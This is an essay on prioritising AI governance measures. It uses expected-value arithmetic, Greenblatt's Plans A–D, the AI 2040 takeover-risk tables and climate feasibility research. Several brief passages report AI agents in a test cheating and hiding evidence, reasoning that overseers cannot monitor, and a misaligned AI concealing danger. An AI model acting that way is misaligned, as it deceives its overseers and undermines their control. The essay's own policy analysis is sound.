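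One such promise has already taken effect. In 2023 Anthropic promised stronger protections for models that could substantially help someone make chemical or biological weapons. In May 2025 it applied them to Claude Opus 4, because it could no longer rule out that the model had reached that level. But the promise was voluntary, and Anthropic was free to rewrite it. The order of 2 June has a trigger, the classified hacking test, but it commits developers to little, because a developer whose model crosses the threshold can still decline to share it.

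The test is the weak point of such a commitment, because a developer that would have to stop after a bad result has a reason not to look very hard for one. The agents in OpenAI's test also cheated and hid the evidence. Hobbhahn told senators that one OpenAI model produced reasoning last year that people could not fully understand, and that researchers have no reliable way to monitor such systems. A commitment would be harder to evade if independent testers ran the evaluations and if other events, such as an agent escaping from its test environment, could also trigger it.

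Verification takes the longest to prepare, so work on it has to start first. Negotiators can agree on a limit in a week, but they can't build a registry of chips or train inspectors in that time. If a registry takes two years to build and an agreement is politically possible for only six months, work has to begin at least 18 months before that period starts, when few politicians are asking for it. Until the registry is ready, companies will keep selling chips that nobody is tracking.

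The historical agreements avoided most of this delay. Navies in 1922 already had ways to count one another's battleships, and the Iran deal relied on IAEA inspectors, who had been checking nuclear sites for decades. AI has nothing comparable yet. The outside auditors whom frontier developers are supposed to hire by 31 December could be the start of an inspectorate if they get enough access to learn the work and the companies keep them on after attention moves elsewhere.

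## Combining adoption chances with technical risk in one calculation

Someone has to start work on a chip registry before anyone knows whether there will be a treaty to use it. Whether that work is worthwhile depends on how likely the treaty is as well as on how much it would help. The simplest way to combine the two is to multiply them:

value = adoption probability × risk reduction if adopted.

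A measure's adoption probability is the estimated chance that it is in place in time to matter. Its risk reduction is the number of percentage points by which it would lower the chance of catastrophe. Suppose that chance is 30% if nobody adopts anything new. This figure and the others in the example are illustrative rather than measured.

| Measure | Risk reduction if adopted | Adoption probability | Value |
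|---|---|---|---|
| Verified international limit | 20 points | 10% | 2.0 points |
| National licensing | 8 points | 40% | 3.2 points |
| Company measures | 3 points | 90% | 2.7 points |

The international limit would do far more good than company measures or licensing, but it is so unlikely to be adopted that it ranks last. It would match company measures if its chance of adoption were 13.5%, and licensing if it were 16%. This ranking is fragile because few observers of diplomacy could tell a 10% chance from a 16% one.

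Negotiators can also weaken a treaty to make its adoption more likely. If a version with less intrusive inspections cut the risk by only 12 points but had a 25% chance of adoption, its expected risk reduction would be 3.0 points, 50% more than the stronger treaty's.

### Where extra effort does the most good

Total value is a poor guide to where anyone should work next. Company measures are worth 2.7 points, but they will probably happen whether or not a campaigner spends the year on them. What matters to the campaigner is how much the value would change. For small changes, that is roughly

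change in value = (risk reduction × change in probability) + (probability × change in risk reduction).

Raising each measure's chance of adoption by two percentage points adds 0.40 points for the treaty, 0.16 for licensing and 0.06 for company measures. The treaty ranks first by this gain, although it ranks last by total value. The chance of adopting company measures can rise by only ten more percentage points, so even making their adoption certain would add just 0.3 points.

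Raising a treaty's chance of adoption by two percentage points may be much harder than doing the same for a national law. In this example, one point for the treaty is worth as much as 2.5 for licensing, so a team that could raise licensing's chance by six points in the time it takes to raise the treaty's by two should work on licensing.

Researchers who make measures more effective have reason to work on the ones most likely to be adopted. Improving the treaty's risk reduction by two points adds only 0.2 points of expected reduction, because the treaty has a 10% chance of being adopted. The same improvement to company measures, which have a 90% chance, adds 1.8 points. Lobbyists raise the chance of adoption instead, so they have reason to work on the measure that would reduce risk the most if adopted.

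### When one measure changes the chances of another

The calculation has so far treated the measures as separate, but a licensing law could make a treaty easier to reach. American negotiators could offer China rules that already bound American companies, and the inspectors would have had some practice. Suppose licensing, once passed, lifts the treaty's chance from 10% to 20%. Pursuing licensing is then worth

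0.4 × 8 + 0.4 × (0.20 − 0.10) × 20 = 3.2 + 0.8 = 4.0 points.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who runs the AI Futures Project, now favours this order, according to the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

Passing a law can also reduce the pressure for a treaty, if legislators decide that the law has dealt with the problem. If licensing lowered the chance of a treaty below 3.75%, pursuing licensing would be worth less than pursuing company measures.

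The 4.0 figure also depends on adding the effects of the different measures together, which can't be quite right here, since the three would take 31 points off a risk of 30%. It is more realistic to assume that each measure removes a fixed share of whatever risk remains. The treaty removes two thirds, which is 20 points if the risk is 30%, but only 14.7 if licensing has already cut it to 22%. On that assumption, pursuing licensing is worth 3.6 points rather than 4.0, and adopting all three measures leaves a risk of 6.6%.

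### When danger and political will rise together

Multiplying a treaty's average chance of adoption by its average reduction in risk can seriously undervalue it if governments are more likely to adopt it when AI is more dangerous. Suppose two worlds are equally likely. In one, frontier AI is very dangerous and its dangers frighten governments. In the other, it is fairly manageable and governments see little need for a treaty.

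| | Dangerous world | Manageable world | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk with no new measures | 50% | 10% | 30% |
| Risk reduction from the treaty | 35 points | 5 points | 20 points |
| Chance of the treaty | 18% | 2% | 10% |
| Value of the treaty | 6.3 points | 0.1 points | 3.2 points |

The average risk, risk reduction and chance of adoption are the same as before, but the treaty is worth 3.2 points instead of 2.0 because governments are most likely to adopt it where it would do the most good. It now ties with licensing. The extra 1.2 points are the covariance between the treaty's chance of adoption and its effect.

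In the game model by Roussel and colleagues, pausing becomes a state's best response once the risk of catastrophe passes a threshold, which gives some reason to expect this pattern. However, governments react to the danger they perceive. Kokotajlo warns that a capable, misaligned AI might hide the problem until it no longer needed to, in which case the dangerous world could look calm for too long. If the chances in the table were reversed, with 2% in the dangerous world and 18% in the manageable one, the treaty would be worth only 0.8 points.

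More capable AI could also be harder to restrain because people rely on it more. *The Closing Window* (2026) argues that as AI spreads through the economy, the armed forces and daily life, the most visible losses from restraint will grow, even though continuing AI development would probably do more harm. Job losses and misuse could shift opinion toward restraint. Forecasters who expect the treaty to become more likely as the danger grows therefore need to explain why fear will grow faster than dependence.

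A commenter on AI Futures Project's July 2026 announcement of a new scenario argued that, because political will is lacking, most effort should go into preparing for the unlikely futures in which it suddenly appears. He called this "playing to our outs", a card player's phrase for relying on the few draws that can still win. In the table, 98% of the treaty's value comes from the dangerous world, so anyone drafting a treaty should write it with that world in mind. Leaders there are frightened and may accept inspections they would reject today.

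### Broken agreements and backlash

Governments can sign a treaty and then break it or let it lapse. The AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2040* recommends a deal in which the United States and China delay superintelligence until 2040. According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, the AI Futures Project estimates a roughly 48% chance that such an agreement would collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years.

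Applying that figure to the treaty in the example shows how much durability matters. If a treaty that fails still cuts the risk by 5 points, because the time it bought was useful, the average reduction is 0.52 × 20 + 0.48 × 5 = 12.8 points, and the treaty's value drops from 2.0 to about 1.3.

A collapse could also leave the world worse off than if nobody had signed. Companies may keep buying chips during a slowdown, and Kokotajlo thinks developers who resumed the race might have ten or even a hundred times as much compute as when they stopped. If a collapse added 5 points to the risk, the average reduction would be 8 points and the treaty would be worth 0.8.

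*AI 2040* proposes a remedy for this. China would build its new data centres in Canada and the United States would build its own in Mongolia, so that each could destroy the other's chips if the deal broke down. Friedman objects that governments would be tempted to seize or sabotage such exposed sites, or to destroy them in response to a false alarm. *AI 2040 is it actually a deal*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that radar can detect a missile launch but no comparable tool could detect the start of an AI takeoff. It predicts that leaders would hesitate to make their economy so vulnerable to a rival. The provision is meant to limit the harm if a treaty fails, but it could therefore also reduce the chance that governments agree to one.

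Failed campaigns can do harm too, for example by convincing companies or a rival government that safety proposals are a trick. Suppose a failed attempt adds *b* points to the risk. With adoption probability *p* and risk reduction *R*, the value of trying is

*pR* − (1 − *p*)*b*.

The treaty campaign is worthwhile only if *b* is below 2.2 points. The limit is 5.3 points for licensing and 27 for company measures. Backlash matters much more for proposals with a low chance of adoption because their campaigns usually fail. But *b* can also be negative. After Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, he sought advice that helped to produce SB 53. If a failed treaty campaign similarly lowered the risk by one point, attempting one would be worth 2.9 points instead of 2.0.

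A treaty that works can also prolong other risks. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) points out that a long delay leaves people exposed to dangers that advanced AI might have reduced, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. If each year of delay added 0.2 points of such risk, a ten-year delay would subtract 2 from the treaty's 20 points.

Critics on LessWrong worry more about governments abusing their power: they could accept *AI 2040*'s plan, then quietly drop its privacy protections and keep its surveillance powers. Kokotajlo replied that the alternatives, except an indefinite halt to frontier development, would be more vulnerable to such abuse, because his plan spreads frontier AI across many companies and countries and lets the public see how developers train it. Neither side quantified this risk, and a calculation that counts only catastrophes caused by AI systems would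 leave it out.

### Feasibility as a filter, a probability or a cost

Multiplying by the probability of adoption is one way to account for political feasibility. Some writers instead discard any proposal that seems politically impossible, while others treat political resistance as an obstacle that effort can reduce.

| Treatment | Rule | Result in the example | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter | Discard anything with less than a 20% chance | The treaty is out and licensing wins | It would also discard a 19% treaty worth 3.8 points |
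| Probability | Multiply the chance by the risk reduction | Licensing wins and the treaty is last | It takes today's odds as given |
| Cost | Compare what the same effort would add | It depends on how hard each chance is to raise | Nobody knows those costs well |

*Against Coercion* (2026) comes close to using a filter. It calls an immediate, permanent and universal freeze on developing superintelligence the safest choice, but sees "virtually no chance" that political and social consensus will bring one about, and argues for a different approach. That is reasonable if the chance is tiny. At 1%, the treaty in the example is worth 0.2 points, so ignoring it would lose little. But people who dismiss a proposal rarely say whether they put its chance at 1% or 10%.

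*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) assumes that the political obstacles have mostly gone. It rates how feasible various verification tools are if governments are as determined as the United States was after the attacks of 11 September 2001, and calls its assumptions "very optimistic". These ratings are useful for estimating what a treaty could achieve, if they are combined with a separate estimate of how likely that determination is. But they don't fully separate political from technical difficulty. A tool gets the lowest rating if it is either especially hard politically or a very difficult technical project, so a reader can't tell which problem it has.

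Another shortcut is to compare plans by counting the conditions each needs to succeed. *We need breadth-first AI safety plans* describes a report by Peter Barnett and Aaron Scher, who favour building the ability to switch off dangerous AI and then halting frontier development. In its reading of the report, this strategy depends on fewer conditions than the alternatives and has several ways to succeed. Counting can mislead if some conditions are harder to meet than others. A plan that needs one condition with a 10% chance is less likely to work than a plan that needs three independent conditions with a 60% chance each, which succeeds about 22% of the time.

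Treating political difficulty as a drawback to be weighed makes the most sense when political will can change. Political will is how much decision-makers will give up to reduce a risk. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the American and Chinese governments are not worried enough to halt AI development now. They suggest starting with less demanding steps and taking more substantial ones as political will grows.

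Suppose a donor has $30 million, and raising a measure's chance of adoption by one percentage point costs $5 million for the treaty, $3 million for licensing and $1 million for company measures. Spending all the money on the treaty raises its chance by six points and lowers the risk by 1.2 points. Spending it all on licensing raises its chance by ten points and lowers the risk by 0.8 points. Company measures reach a 100% chance after the first $10 million, which lowers the risk by only 0.3 points. Licensing would become the better choice if each percentage point for the treaty cost more than $7.5 million.

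The treatments also lead to different arguments about the same plan. Some readers of *AI 2040* said its deal was never going to happen. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, answered "Not with that attitude", and told anyone who believed that to get to work on an alternative. He is right that a low chance can be a reason to try harder, but more effort doesn't reduce some obstacles. Friedman argues that China would want access to algorithms and time to catch up, and that those are the concessions Washington is most likely to refuse. A bigger campaign for the same terms would not resolve that conflict.

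### Greenblatt's plans

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, started from the amount of political will instead of from a list of measures. In *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025) he asked what people who want to prevent an AI takeover should do at each level of will. When there is less will, there is also less time for safety work before AI systems become extremely powerful. Charbel Raphael, another safety researcher, set out the estimates in a table when he replied:

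| Plan | Who is willing to act | Chance of this situation | Takeover risk in it | Contribution to total risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | The US and China, through a strong agreement | 5% | 7% | 0.35% |
| B | The US government, by protecting its developers' lead | 10% | 13% | 1.30% |
| C | The leading developer, by spending its lead on safety | 25% | 20% | 5.00% |
| D | A small group inside a developer that keeps racing | 45% | 45% | 20.25% |
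| E | Almost nobody | 15% | 75% | 11.25% |
| Total | | 100% | | 38.15% |

More than half of the total risk comes from Plan D. Technical research that made takeover a tenth less likely under Plan D would lower the total by about 2 percentage points. The same improvement under Plan A would lower it by 0.035 percentage points, because Plan A is unlikely and already fairly safe. This is a strong argument for safety methods that a small team can use quickly and with few resources inside a company that won't slow down.

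The figures also show that increases in political will matter most when will is low. Moving one percentage point of probability from Plan E to Plan D lowers the total by 0.30 points, and moving one from D to C lowers it by 0.25. Moving one from C to B lowers it by only 0.07, and from B to A by 0.06. On these numbers, turning a careless leading developer into a careful one achieves most of what a treaty would. A campaign for a treaty might have that effect even if no government signed, provided it persuaded companies to take the danger more seriously.

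One of Raphael's three main objections was that Plan B overlooks China. Under this plan the United States has one to three years to spend on safety, but it can't use that time if a Chinese competitor is close behind. Greenblatt replied briefly, suggesting sabotage of Chinese AI companies. Raphael then asked Anthropic's model Claude for a new estimate of the takeover risk under Plan B, and the estimate rose from 13% to about 27%, with a range of 15% to 45%.

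An estimate from a chatbot isn't much evidence about China, but it is a useful test of whether the plans' risk figures are consistent. If only Plan B's figure changes, the total risk rises by 1.4 points, to 39.6%. But Plan B would then be more dangerous than Plan C, which is at 20%, even though Plan B has more political will and more time. Anyone who accepts the objection has to raise the figure for Plan C as well, because a company that uses its lead to work on safety has the same competitor behind it. Claude's revision did extend to Plans C and D, and since those plans are much more likely than Plan B, a small increase in their figures would affect the total more.

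The table also counts only the risk of takeover by AI systems. Elsewhere Raphael puts the chance of extreme concentration of power, loss of democracy or people gradually losing control at about 40%, compared with roughly 10% for a direct takeover after safeguards. A plan that gave one government a long lead could look good in the table and still increase the danger he considers more likely.

### The plans in AI 2040

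Greenblatt also co-wrote *AI 2040* with five others, and it uses the same letters for similar plans. Eli Lifland, another co-author, compared the plans in a supplement, and Hamamoto (2026) reports the results in *What Is AI 2040?*. The years are the time between the first AI that can fully automate coding and the first that could take over. The outcome estimates assume that somebody attempts the plan from early 2029. The last column shows the range of odds that five of the co-authors gave for each plan happening.

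| Plan | Years | Chance of avoiding takeover | Chance of a great future | Odds that it happens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: verified US–China slowdown | About 6 | 72% | 42% | 3–15% |
| B: sabotage China and spend the lead on safety | 2–3 | 50% | 25% | 8–15% |
| C+: slow down through American regulation | About 1.5 | 45% | 25% | 8–25% |
| C: the leading company spends some of its lead | About 1.1 | 40% | 20% | 10–20% |
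| D: race at nearly full speed | About 1 | 25% | 10% | 25–50% |

All five authors consider Plan D the most likely. Lifland estimates that it allows about 200 researcher-years of safety work, compared with a million under Plan A, and that Plan A devotes 200,000 times as much compute to safety. He says he is "very much not confident" in the precise figures but is confident that Plan A is much better than Plans B to D.

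Someone who trusts the 2025 figures should spend more time persuading the leading company, while someone who trusts Lifland's has more reason to work on governments. In the 2025 table, moving from Plan D to Plan A lowers the takeover risk by 38 points, and moving only to Plan C lowers it by 25. In Lifland's, the same moves lower it by 47 and 15 points. The comparison is loose because the plans' definitions aren't identical.

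*AI 2040* contains the same kind of disagreement among its authors. Greenblatt puts the risk of takeover under Plan C at about 20%, while Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen put it at about 70%. Much of this disagreement is technical and concerns whether a few extra months of careful work would be enough to make AI systems safe. Kokotajlo thinks even a year would probably be too short. If he is right, a deal between companies for three extra months would be little better than no deal, however easy it was to get.

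Estimates of adoption seem even less stable. In an interview, Kokotajlo gives a 5–20% chance of Plan A "or something like it", slightly above the range in the table, perhaps because it covers more possible deals. Lawfare's introduction to a podcast with him mentions that he has already changed his estimate. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review on LessWrong, argues that opinions are shifting so fast that politicians' current views are a poor guide to what they will think next year.

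Whether Plan A or Plan C+ contributes more depends on which author's adoption odds the reader accepts. Plan A is 47 points safer than Plan D, so it contributes 1.4 points at a 3% chance of adoption and 7.1 points at 15%. Plan C+ is 20 points safer than Plan D and contributes between 1.6 and 5.0 points. The value of changing the odds is less uncertain, because moving one percentage point of probability from Plan D to Plan A is worth more than twice as much as moving it to Plan C+.

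Friedman's main complaint is that a scenario cannot test a policy if it assumes the political change that the policy needs. *AI 2040* imagines an alarmed American president who quickly gets companies, Congress and foreign governments to cooperate. The complaint doesn't undermine Lifland's 72%, because that figure estimates what would follow if somebody tried Plan A, but it is a reason not to quote the 72% without the 3–15%. Multiplying the 72% by the 52% chance that the deal survives could count the same failure twice, since the 72% should already allow for the deal breaking down.

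A calculation can rank only the options it includes. A reader of *AI 2040* pointed out that it omits one drastic but politically plausible response, a US government takeover of the AI companies. Lifland's table also has no figures for Plan S, an indefinite halt, although *AI 2040* says that Plan S might be better than Plan A. The authors prefer Plan A because they expect a halt to collapse within a decade or so, with less safety research done in the meantime. This preference depends on how long political agreement would last, so a reader who expects a halt to endure could reasonably rank Plan S first.

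Friedman prefers to start with narrow obligations, such as crisis hotlines and incident notification, and treat Plan A as a distant endpoint. Such steps look nearly worthless if we count only the risk they remove directly. Suppose an agreement to report incidents has a 60% chance of being adopted and would cut risk by half a point, so its direct value is 0.3 points. If adopting it also raised the chance of the treaty that cuts risk by 20 points from 10% to 15%, that would add 0.6 × 0.05 × 20 = 0.6 points, twice its direct value. The case for starting small depends mostly on whether early agreements make later ones more likely.

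## How such models are estimated and tested

Most of the adoption probabilities in these examples are assumptions, including the claim that an incident-reporting deal would raise a treaty's chances from 10% to 15%. Researchers can make better estimates by studying past policies, modeling bargaining, asking forecasters, or having people act out a negotiation. Climate researchers have made the most use of past policies, because they needed to know whether governments would do what their scenarios required.

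### Politics in climate scenarios

Climate scenarios usually come from integrated assessment models, which simulate the economy, energy use and the climate together and calculate the cheapest way to limit warming. The cheapest way may require governments to do things they have never done.

In their 2020 review, *On the political feasibility of climate change mitigation pathways*, Jewell and Cherp asked what has to happen, where and when, and who would have to do it. They then compared the cost of each action with those actors' capacity to bear it. Most members of an international alliance to phase out coal power had plants more than 35 years old and got less than 20% of their electricity from coal. The alliance's pledges covered less than 1% of the emissions that the world's existing coal plants were on course to produce. China had almost half of the world's coal power. Its plants were 12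 years old on average and supplied about 70% of its electricity. Jewell and Cherp concluded that costs were too high for the countries that mattered most, and would probably not fall soon enough to keep warming from ever exceeding 1.5°C.

The first countries to sign a pledge are often those that give up least by signing, so they are a poor guide to how other countries will act. The same caution applies to AI declarations signed mostly by countries with no frontier developer.

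In *A multidimensional feasibility evaluation of low-carbon scenarios*, Brutschin, Pianta and colleagues (2021) scored 90 scenarios for limiting warming to 1.5°C instead of giving an overall verdict. They rated each scenario decade by decade on 24 indicators in five dimensions: geophysical, technological, economic, socio-cultural and institutional. According to a policy brief from IIASA, an Austrian research institute, concern about a change is low if the literature documents one like it, medium if it is a plausible extrapolation, and high if it would be unprecedented and speculative. Concern about wind power, for example, is medium if its share of electricity rises by 10 percentage points in a decade, and high if it rises by 20.

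Institutions caused the most concern, because many scenarios had regions with weak governments cutting emissions very fast. Technology caused much less. Scenarios that delayed action raised significantly more concern overall.

Brutschin and colleagues combine the scores with a geometric mean to limit how far a good score in one dimension can make up for a bad one in another. But if low concern counts as 1 and high concern as 3, four scores of 1 and one of 3 still average only about 1.25. If any one of five parties could block an AI treaty, the worst score would be more informative than any average.

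In *Feasibility of peak temperature targets in light of institutional constraints* (2024), Bertram, Brutschin and colleagues built political limits into the models themselves. They ran 20 scenarios on eight models and capped each region's carbon price and the speed of its emission cuts according to how effective its government was. Without these caps, warming had about a 50% chance of peaking below 1.6°C in the most ambitious scenarios. With the caps, the chance fell to between 5% and 45%, depending on the model and the assumptions, while limits on technology had a smaller effect.

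Bertram and colleagues also recall a prominent 2009 study, which concluded that staying below 2°C would require all countries to cooperate fully from 2010. Countries did not do so, but the target was still achievable in the 2024 models because clean technology had improved faster than expected. Estimates of political feasibility can therefore be wrong because they misjudge technological progress.

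In these three studies politics limits what governments can do. Moore, Lacasse and colleagues (2022), in *Determinants of emissions pathways in the coupled climate–social system*, made policy an outcome of the model instead. Public opinion changes policy, policy changes emissions and the cost of technology, and experience of warming can change opinion. They tested 20,000 sets of assumptions against opinion polls and carbon prices in nine rich countries from 2013 to 2020, and gave more weight to those that fitted. They then ran 100,000 simulations to the end of the century and sorted them into five groups:

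| Pathway | Share of runs | Warming by the 2090s | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modal path | 48.4% | 2.3°C | Very little, as it is the model's typical behaviour |
| Aggressive action | 28.2% | 1.8°C | Support for climate policy spreads quickly |
| Technical challenges | 18.0% | 3.0°C | Policy tightens but technology disappoints |
| Delayed recognition | 3.6% | 3.1°C | Opinion and political systems change slowly |
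| Little and late | 1.8% | 3.6°C | Divided opinion and unresponsive institutions |

Every group came out below the 3.9°C that the model projects without climate policy. In UC Davis' *How Politics, Society and Tech Shape the Path of Climate Change*, Frances Moore says that small changes in how a political system responds can sometimes cascade and drastically change emissions.

The shares of runs are not quite probabilities. For 11 assumptions that the historical test did not cover, Moore and colleagues mostly treated every value in a range as equally likely. Eight years of data also revealed little about how strongly political institutions respond to opinion, one of the factors that most affected the results.

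### What AI research lacks

Researchers who study AI governance have far less data. Moore and colleagues could estimate the effect of a high carbon price from Sweden's decades of experience with one. By December 2026, the EU's duties for general-purpose models had been in force for 16 months and California's SB 53 for 11. That record is too short for anyone to fit a model of how AI laws spread or what they achieve.

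Researchers also have no agreed measure of harm from AI. Climate researchers can convert a policy into tonnes of carbon dioxide and then into degrees of warming, but the expert surveys on AI don't share a definition of catastrophe. Compute is the closest equivalent to a tonne of carbon dioxide, but the amount needed for a given capability keeps falling.

Some of the climate methods would also mislead if researchers copied them directly. A score for government effectiveness explains a lot about coal, but the US and Chinese governments can both restrain a handful of companies and lack only the willingness to go first. Moore and colleagues assume that other countries follow the rich ones after a delay. A model of AI governance in which China followed the United States after a delay would assume an answer to the main question.

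The three levels of concern transfer better to AI. A hotline for AI incidents would rate as low, since rival states have set up many hotlines. Inspecting declared data centres might rate as medium, judging from inspections of nuclear sites. A verified limit on research inside a rival's companies would rate as high, because no state has accepted anything like it.

### Forecasting a bargain

When there is no record to extrapolate from, a forecaster can start from what each stakeholder wants. The political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita has done this since the 1980s. His original model needs three numbers for each stakeholder: its position on the issue, its potential influence, and the importance it attaches to the issue. The simplest forecast from these numbers is a weighted average:

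forecast = Σ(influence × importance × position) / Σ(influence × importance).

Suppose American politicians are arguing over a cap on AI research compute, where 0 means no cap and 100 the strictest version. These figures are invented:

| Stakeholder | Position | Influence | Importance | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House | 20 | 100 | 60 | 6,000 |
| Supporters in the Senate | 80 | 60 | 70 | 4,200 |
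| Frontier developers | 50 | 50 | 100 | 5,000 |
| Open-weight developers | 10 | 30 | 90 | 2,700 |
| Campaign groups | 90 | 20 | 80 | 1,600 |

The weighted average is 45. The weighted median, the position with no more than half of the weight on either side, is 50. If the White House decides that the issue is as important as any other and its score rises from 60 to 100, the average falls only to 41, but the median falls to 20. Neither method accounts for vetoes. With no cap in place, a president whose ideal is 20 would reject anything above 40, so he would veto a law at either of the first two forecasts, 45 and 50.

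Bueno de Mesquita's models add strategy to this. The original calculates, for every pair of stakeholders, whether one would gain by challenging the other, given the support each could expect from third parties. *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (Bueno de Mesquita, 2011) introduced a version in which the players don't know whether an opponent prefers coercion to compromise, or whether it would fight back if coerced. They exchange proposals, learn from the responses and may shift their positions. This version requires a fourth number, resolve, which measures how strongly a player prefers holding its position to reaching a deal.

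The best-known claim for the original model is that it is right 90% of the time. The Hoover Institution quotes Stanley Feder, a former CIA analyst, as saying that the agency got this result on scores of issues, with forecasts made before the events. Bueno de Mesquita admits that what the figure means is less clear than he would like, because most of the assessments don't say how they measured accuracy. The forecasting researcher Kesten Green objected that the government analysts who supplied the model's inputs were also right about 90% of the time. Bueno de Mesquita replied that, by Feder's count, the model was exactly right about 60% of the time, and the analysts half as often.

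European Union decisions allow a more open test. The table gives the average error, in points on a 100-point scale, when every government has equal influence.

| Method | Nine issues with data on resolve | 162 issues without it |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21.5 | 30.2 |
| 2011 model | 8.9 | 22.8 |
| Weighted average | 11.8 | 22.5 |

On the larger set, the weighted average clearly beat the original model and matched the new one. Bueno de Mesquita argues that EU governments bargain constantly and trade favours, whereas he built his models for settings where players can threaten each other. His new model did somewhat better than the weighted average on 37 issues where the EU had no existing policy to fall back on, but its best result is based on nine cases.

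Talks between the United States and China on AI are closer to the setting Bueno de Mesquita had in mind. But using his method would mean estimating the positions of officials who keep them secret, and outsiders have found the method hard to check. Scholz, Calbert and Smith (2011), in *UNRAVELLING BUENO DE MESQUITA’S GROUP DECISION MODEL*, reported that the open literature contained no clear account of his earlier model, and they had to piece it together from many publications. For AI policy, the weighted average plus a check for vetoes seems a sensible place to start, because anyone can see which input produced the answer.

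### Tournaments and markets

Forecasting tournaments score people's predictions directly, without a model. One common measure, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A 10% forecast scores 0.01 if the event doesn't happen and 0.81 if it does, and the lowest average wins. Sites such as Metaculus collect forecasts on AI laws, and people can bet on some of these laws in prediction markets.

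These methods work best on questions that resolve soon and resemble many others. The earlier comparison of measures depended on whether a treaty's chance was 10% or 16%. We would need about 330 independent cases to tell whether events a forecaster gives a 10% chance actually happen 10% or 16% of the time, with a 5% chance of error either way. There have not been that many AI treaty proposals that two great powers seriously considered. A forecaster's record on other political questions is some evidence, but it may not carry over to such an unusual one.

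Markets can also price conditional questions, such as the chance of catastrophe if governments sign a treaty and the chance if they don't. The difference between the two prices can be far from the treaty's actual effect. In the earlier example, two worlds are equally likely, and governments have an 18% chance of signing in the dangerous world and a 2% chance in the manageable one. If they sign, there is a 90% chance that the world is the dangerous one. The risk of catastrophe is 14% with a treaty and 28% without one, so accurate prices would differ by 14 points. But when governments sign, the treaty lowers the risk by 32 points on average. The prices may also be inaccurate, because nobody expects to collect a bet after the worst catastrophes.

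### Acting out the negotiation

Role-play has done surprisingly well in tests on past conflicts. Green (2004), in *Further Evidence on Game Theory, Simulated Interaction, and Unaided Judgement*, compared three ways of forecasting decisions in eight conflicts:

| Method | Forecasts | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| Students using unaided judgement | 357 | 32% |
| Game theorists | 102 | 31% |
| Simulated interaction, in which people play the parties | 105 | 62% |

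A related thesis, *Forecasting Decisions in Conflicts*, adds that people who systematically compared each conflict with similar past ones were right 45% of the time. Expertise made no apparent difference to accuracy, although experts had expected it to. Eight conflicts is a small sample, even with many forecasts about them.

The best-documented exercise on AI is *Intelligence Rising*, in which teams play governments and AI companies over several years of imagined progress. Its players have included officials, company staff, researchers and students. In *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe what facilitators saw in 43 games over four years. Races between teams were destabilising. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them robust. Cybersecurity was critical, and unexpected crises could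 change the course of a game.

More recent exercises have focused on crises and fast AI progress. The AI Futures Project ran about 25 while preparing its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. In a 2025 RAND series, participants played senior American officials responding to an AI-driven cyberattack of uncertain origin.

None of these exercises has a known outcome to compare with, which is the main advantage of Green's tests. The organisers also decide how fast AI improves and whether inspections work, so a result may reflect their rules more than the players' choices. If an agreement collapsed in six games out of ten, the true rate of collapse could plausibly be from 26% to 88%, even if the games were a fair sample of possible futures. Exercises are more useful for finding out which clause a player refuses, and why, than for estimating how often a treaty would fail.

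The patterns from *Intelligence Rising* resemble events in 2026, when a break-in by AI agents helped bring two rival governments to a weak agreement. The facilitators wrote their account two years earlier, so the resemblance counts slightly in the game's favour.

### False precision and wishful limits

Critics of feasibility estimates object that a figure like 10% looks like a measurement when it is closer to a guess. A range conveys the uncertainty better and can show whether it matters. *AI 2040* puts the chance of its US–China deal at 3–15%. A treaty that removed 20 points of risk would then be worth between 0.6 and 3.0 points. National licensing was worth 3.2 in the same example, so it stays ahead across the whole range. If licensing had a 30% chance of adoption instead of 40%, it would be worth 2.4, and the ranking would depend on which estimate of the deal's chances we used. This kind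 of sensitivity test shows which guesses deserve more work.

A range of estimates does not help if all the contributors share a bias. People who dislike a measure may call it impossible, and its supporters may mistake their enthusiasm for evidence. Jewell and Cherp see the second mistake in climate debates, where advocates hope that strong motivation will make up for a lack of capacity. They acknowledge that it sometimes does. Pakistan, alarmed by India's bomb programme, built a nuclear power plant when its economy was only $13 billion. Most countries that built one had economies of more than $50 billion. One way to detect the bias is to collect estimates from people who want opposite outcomes. If opponents and supporters of a pause both put its chance near 5%, their preferences probably aren't driving the estimate.

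The campaign to ban landmines shows that experts can correctly identify an obstacle to a treaty and still misjudge whether the treaty will happen. In 1996 many diplomats considered a total ban unrealistic, because formal disarmament talks worked by consensus and major military powers objected. That October Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, invited willing governments to negotiate a treaty outside those talks. In December 1997, 122 states signed it. The United States, Russia and China stayed out, as the sceptics would have predicted. The same route would be much less useful for AI, since a treaty without the United States and China would leave out nearly all frontier developers.

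The Kyoto Protocol on climate change failed in the United States, as expected. In July 1997 the Senate voted 95 to 0 against joining any climate treaty that set no new limits for developing countries. Negotiators agreed on such a treaty that December. President Clinton's administration signed it but never sent it to the Senate, because it had no chance there. The forecast that the Senate would reject the treaty was almost certainly right, since it rested on a recorded vote and a stated condition that the treaty did not meet.

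### Forecasts that make themselves true

When the evidence is weaker, a forecast of failure can help cause the failure. Suppose a treaty has a 25% chance of succeeding if its supporters draft texts and train inspectors, and a 5% chance if they don't. They will do the work only if a respected forecaster gives the treaty at least a 20% chance. Forecasts of 25% and 5% would then both be accurate, because each would lead supporters to act in the way that makes it true. One therefore couldn't use a scoring rule to determine which forecaster had done more harm.

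Forecasters can avoid this trap by publishing both the chance of success if supporters try and the chance if they don't. The first matches Gilabert and Lawford-Smith's definition of feasibility. Supporters can also see from the difference how much their work would improve the odds, whereas a single figure of 5% would only discourage them.

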